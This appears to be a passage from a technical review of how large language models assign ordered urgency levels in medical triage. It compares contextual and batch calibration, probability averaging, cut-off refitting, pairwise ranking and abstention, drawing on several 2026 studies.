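A model may favour some answers regardless of the case. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). When the researchers reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant very positive, each model judged between 8.5% and 19.5% of the same reviews differently.

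Contextual calibration uses an empty case to measure a model's preference for particular levels. The developer replaces the patient's message with "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each level, then divides the model's probabilities for real messages by those figures. The example below uses invented numbers, rescaled to add up to 100%.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty case | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
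| Patient, before correction | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Patient, after correction | 13% | 19% | 45% | 23% |

The answer changes from D to C because the model gave D a lower probability for this patient than for no patient at all.

Batch calibration uses real cases instead of an empty one. As *RBCorr* (2026) describes it, the developer averages each label's log-probability over a batch of cases, then subtracts that average from the label's log-probability for each case. This needs no gold labels.

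Both methods have a weakness in triage. Choosing D for an empty message may be sensible caution rather than a bias. Batch calibration penalises any level the model chooses often, even if most patients belong there, so in a US emergency department, where level 3 is by far the most common, it could change correct level 3 answers to other levels.

Calibration has worked poorly on ordered labels. In tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 2.9 percentage points and made its answers slightly more sensitive to the reversed numbering. In the CORDIAL experiments, Wang and colleagues found that batch calibration did not improve the models' probabilities. In *RBCorr*, batch calibration gave the largest gains in accuracy on questions with four choices, but those choices had no order.

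*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that, with two labels, these corrections all move the cut-off on a single score and differ only in where they put it. A hospital with reviewed cases can choose the cut-off directly.

### Reading all the probabilities

A single letter hides how close the decision was, but developers can recover this if they have access to the probability of each option.

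These probabilities can be used as weights to average the scores of the levels. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) has a model judge whether there is enough evidence for a clinical answer, using five levels scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the model gives the fourth level 60% and the fifth 40%, the average is 0.85. Averaging also accounted for most of the improvement from TRACT, the training method for text graders.

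An average can mislead on an urgency scale because it treats the levels as equally spaced and, as with RAFT, can land on a middle level to which the model gave little or no probability.

The probabilities may also add little information. In the CORDIAL experiments, the models gave their top answer an average probability of 92–96%, but the main model was right for only 66–75% of the Amazon reviews and 32% of the video clips. That left so little probability for the other levels that the raw figures are almost no help in identifying close cases.

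Decision models are newer systems that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, with four general-purpose models that had to state their probabilities. On 135 rounds from CARE-BENCH, the test that lets models request details, Jev chose the right action less reliably than three of the general-purpose models. Its probabilities had the smallest squared error of the five. But by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, they were slightly worse than giving every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each action was.

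The study also used 453 health conversations that physicians had sorted into emergencies, non-emergencies and a middle category of "conditional" emergencies, which are urgent only if certain facts turn out to be true. Jev recognised 86% of the 180 conditional cases, and the other models recognised between 62% and 79%. These figures are fairly high, but they do not show that probabilities helped, because the researchers took the most likely category as the answer and did not run the same models without asking for probabilities.

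### Fitting the cut-offs to reviewed cases

Suppose doctors have reviewed twelve patients, four at each level of the Nigerian scale, and two models have scored each patient's severity from 0 to 100. Both models use cut-offs at 33 and 67.

| Gold label | Scores from the shifted model | Scores from the confused model |
|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 30, 35, 40, 45 | 30, 35, 40, 45 |
| Refer today | 70, 75, 80, 85 | 70, 80, 90, 98 |
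| Refer now | 90, 92, 95, 98 | 72, 85, 92, 95 |

The two models give identical answers. Each rates one of the four mild patients correctly, the other three "refer today", and all eight remaining patients "refer now". Recall is 25% for the mild level, 0% for "refer today" and 100% for "refer now".

The shifted model's scores were too high but in the right order, so moving the cut-offs to 57 and 87 corrects every answer. Accuracy on the middle level rises from 0 to 100%.

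The same change corrects the confused model's mild cases, but it cannot separate the middle cases from the emergencies. Wherever the upper cut-off goes, at most five of those eight patients get the right level. With a cut-off at 91, for example, three of the four middle cases and two of the four emergencies do. The AUROC for these two groups is 0.56, barely better than chance, and moving the cut-off does not change it. The original letters alone would not have shown which model was worth repairing.

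A real hospital would need more than twelve patients, but the number may not be large. CORDIAL corrects a model's probabilities with five adjustable quantities, including the offset and gain described earlier. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CORDIAL with 20 labelled texts achieved the same log loss as the strongest alternative with 28–54. More flexible methods overtook CORDIAL only when they had hundreds or thousands of labels.

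Trusting a model less does not correct a shift in its ratings. Suppose the model is certain that a case is level 3, but the case belongs at level 4, which makes up 20% of all cases. A cautious user might give the model's answer a weight of 70% and the general frequencies 30%. Level 4 then gets a probability of 30% of 20%, or 6%, compared with 20% if the user had ignored the model. The correction has to move probability from the level the model assigned to the neighbouring level.

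Temperature scaling, the most common form of calibration, cannot do this either. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results:

new p_k = p_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Temperature scaling with τ = 2 changes probabilities of 1, 4, 25 and 70% for levels A to D to 6, 12, 31 and 51%. This makes the model less certain, but no value of τ changes the order of the four levels, so the model's top answer and its level recall stay the same. Temperature scaling matters only for rules that compare a probability with a fixed cut-off, such as sending patients to hospital when the probability of D is above 60%.

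A large improvement in calibration can therefore leave a model's judgments of the middle levels unchanged. On the video clips, temperature scaling with 20 labels cut the main model's log loss from 5.81 to 1.68 without changing any of its top answers. Giving all seven levels equal probability would score 1.95, so the raw probabilities were much worse than uniform guessing and the scaled ones were better.

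Cut-offs may also work less well on new patients. You et al. chose cut-offs for deciding when Jev should ask for more information, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of the rounds that needed no question. On new cases, the false-alarm rate was 15–16%. A hospital should therefore check its cut-offs on patients it did not use to set them, and consider the harm each kind of mistake could do when choosing them.

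CORDIAL's tests used product reviews and sentiment, and the main results are log losses, so these experiments do not show how refitting affects the middle of an urgency scale. CORDIAL was about as accurate as a simpler combination of calibration methods.

### Comparing patients in pairs

Comparing two patients to decide which is sicker may be easier for a model than assigning a level to either. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on such comparisons, using 10,000 pairs of patients from a San Francisco emergency department. The two patients in each pair had different levels on the Emergency Severity Index, with 1,000 pairs for each combination of levels. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5-mini on 114,052 pairs of children.

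| Levels compared | Adults, GPT-4 | Children, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 61% |
| 2 and 3 | 75% | 78% |
| 3 and 4 | 85% | 65% |
| 4 and 5 | 68% | 70% |
| 1 and 5 | 100% | 96% |
| All pairs | 89% | 73% |

Both models were nearly perfect at the extremes and much weaker on some neighbouring levels. The overall figures are not directly comparable, because the children's pairs followed the natural mix of patients, and half of those pairs compared level 3 with level 4. GPT-4's accuracy was 83% when weighted to the natural mix of adult patients.

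On 500 of the pairs, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time and a resident physician 86%. Both read notes that a physician had written after triage, which may have included information the nurse didn't have when choosing the level.

When there are no ties, accuracy on pairs from two levels equals the AUROC between them, so GPT-4's pairwise accuracy can be used to estimate how well its ranking could assign levels. The noisy-judge model, applied to the four results for neighbouring levels with each cut-off halfway between two levels, predicts recall of about 78, 46, 45, 40 and 63% for levels 1 to 5. The same calculation predicts 96% accuracy on pairs from levels 2 and 4, close to the 95% that Williams and colleagues measured. A language model that picks the sicker patient 89% of the time could therefore still put fewer than half of the middle cases at the right level.

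GPT-5-mini also tended to rank younger children as sicker, a bias that a single set of cut-offs cannot remove. When it compared an infant with an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was more urgent, but only 52% if the adolescent was. Separate cut-offs for each age group might correct part of this bias.

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons to sort a doctor's inbox. Its test, PMR-Bench, has 1,569 patient messages: 1,121 from Reddit, 388 from a US hospital and 60 written by experts. The messages have six levels of urgency, from "emergency" to "no medical attention needed".

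The model compares every pair of messages, which is 435 pairs for an inbox of 30. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the message shown first or second. Clearer wins count for more, and the message with the highest total goes to the top.

Again, accuracy fell as the levels got closer. On the hospital messages, Qwen3-32B chose correctly in 90% of pairs at least four levels apart, 76% of those two or three levels apart, and 58% of those less than two levels apart. Some of the closest pairs have no clear answer. In the expert-written inbox, the counts imply that both messages were at the same level in 60 of the 185 closest pairs.

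Comparing pairs of messages sorted the inbox better than asking for a level in six of nine cases, which covered three models without fine-tuning and three sources of messages. Gatto and colleagues scored each sorted inbox by whether urgent messages were near the top and not near the bottom. Qwen3-32B's score on the hospital messages fell from 0.62 when asked for levels to 0.42 when comparing pairs. The clear gains came from fine-tuning models on comparisons, which changes their weights. Many of the labels are uncertain because a language model inferred them from clinicians' replies.

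A ranking still needs cut-offs before it can be used to decide what a patient should do. The top-ranked of 30 messages may describe a heart attack or, on a quiet day, a cough. The order may be enough for a nurse deciding whom to see next, but a person asking a chatbot for advice at home has no other patients to be compared with. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, make a similar point about AI triage in general. Four studies of adults had a pooled AUROC of 0.874, but this does not establish that the systems do well at the cut-offs clinicians would use.

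Reference cases with known levels can provide the missing cut-offs. If a patient seems more urgent than the reviewed B cases and less urgent than the reviewed D cases, the patient is probably a C. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested comparisons with labelled examples on sentiment and found no gain. Qwen3-8B was 0.6 to 20 points less accurate than when it chose a level directly, depending on how they combined the comparisons.

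### Letting the model abstain

A system can also leave the difficult cases to someone else. For example, it could send patients to hospital if their probability of an emergency is above 70%, rule out an emergency if it is below 5%, and ask more questions or call a nurse for everyone in between.

In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 decision models on 233 synthetic and 10,000 real cases. The best models triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly. On the real cases, they agreed with an existing triage algorithm 56.1% of the time. That algorithm also makes mistakes, so the 56.1% is not an accuracy rate.

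The models were more promising as an early check for emergencies. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.87 using a user's age and similar details, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With an error margin of 5%, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten the questionnaires in triage systems but should not replace the systems.

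Whether a 5% margin is safe depends on which errors it counts. If one user in twenty has an emergency, a program that tells everyone they are fine is wrong only 5% of the time, so a hospital would need a separate limit on missed emergencies.

Deciding whether someone has an emergency also does not separate the middle levels from each other. The half of users the model cannot decide on probably include many patients near the border between C and D, and leaving them out can make recall look better than it is. If a model abstains on 50 of 100 C cases and gets 40 of the other 50 right, its recall is 80% on the cases it decided but 40% on all 100.

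Abstaining works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

The probabilities from decision models are more useful, but a safe threshold for one model may be unsafe for another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) checked the answers that 13 models gave a probability of at least 90%. Of these, 1.7% of Jev's answers were wrong, compared with 12.8% of Solar Decide Flash's. *Chinese Decision* (2026) recommends using labelled cases from the intended use to set the threshold. Its three models were right on 93–95% of difficult decisions when the least confident fifth were left out, and on over 99%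 when the least confident half were left out.

Models rarely abstain when "ask for more information" is just another option on the list. In the CARE-BENCH rounds, Jev chose it for 3 of the 37 patients who needed it, and the best of the other four models chose it for 10. You et al. then asked Jev in a separate question whether it had enough information. Jev recognised 36 of the 37, but also requested more information in 54 of the 98 rounds that needed none. The separate question mostly made Jev request information by default instead of answering.

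### What better prompts add

Prompting is the only fix with before-and-after results for individual middle levels, and the results described earlier are mixed. Examples in the prompt helped Mixtral recognise moderate and high suicide risk but made it worse at recognising low risk. They helped GPT-4o at every level of harmful content. The short instruction in CARE-BENCH raised recall for non-urgent care mostly by making the models recommend a doctor more often.

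Examples can also make a model worse. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-8B five examples of each level lowered its accuracy by 7.1 points. In the CORDIAL experiments, the main model usually did about as well with 20 to 100 labelled texts in its prompt as when the researchers used the same texts to correct its output. But its log loss was two to three times higher with the texts in the prompt, so its probabilities were much less useful for setting cut-offs or deciding when to abstain.

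Step-by-step prompts have also had mixed results. One produced the best agreement with nurses in the German hospital study, while another lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the Boston records. Neither result shows what happened at the middle levels. Telling a model how bad each mistake would be can move its cut-off for emergency care, but researchers have tested this only on yes-or-no decisions.

Telling Qwen3-8B that the labels were in order added 2.8 points to its accuracy. Reducing the scale from five levels to three added 25 points, but random guessing would also gain about 13 points from that change. A shorter scale may be reasonable if two neighbouring levels lead to the same action. But if a clinic merges "see a doctor within weeks" with "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", someone other than the model has to distinguish the urgency of the growing mole from that of Bell's palsy.

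A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Granite 4 8B was 9.1 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt, but 9.6 points less accurate with the settings that had worked best for Qwen. A hospital that replaces its model would therefore have to test both the prompt and the cut-offs again.
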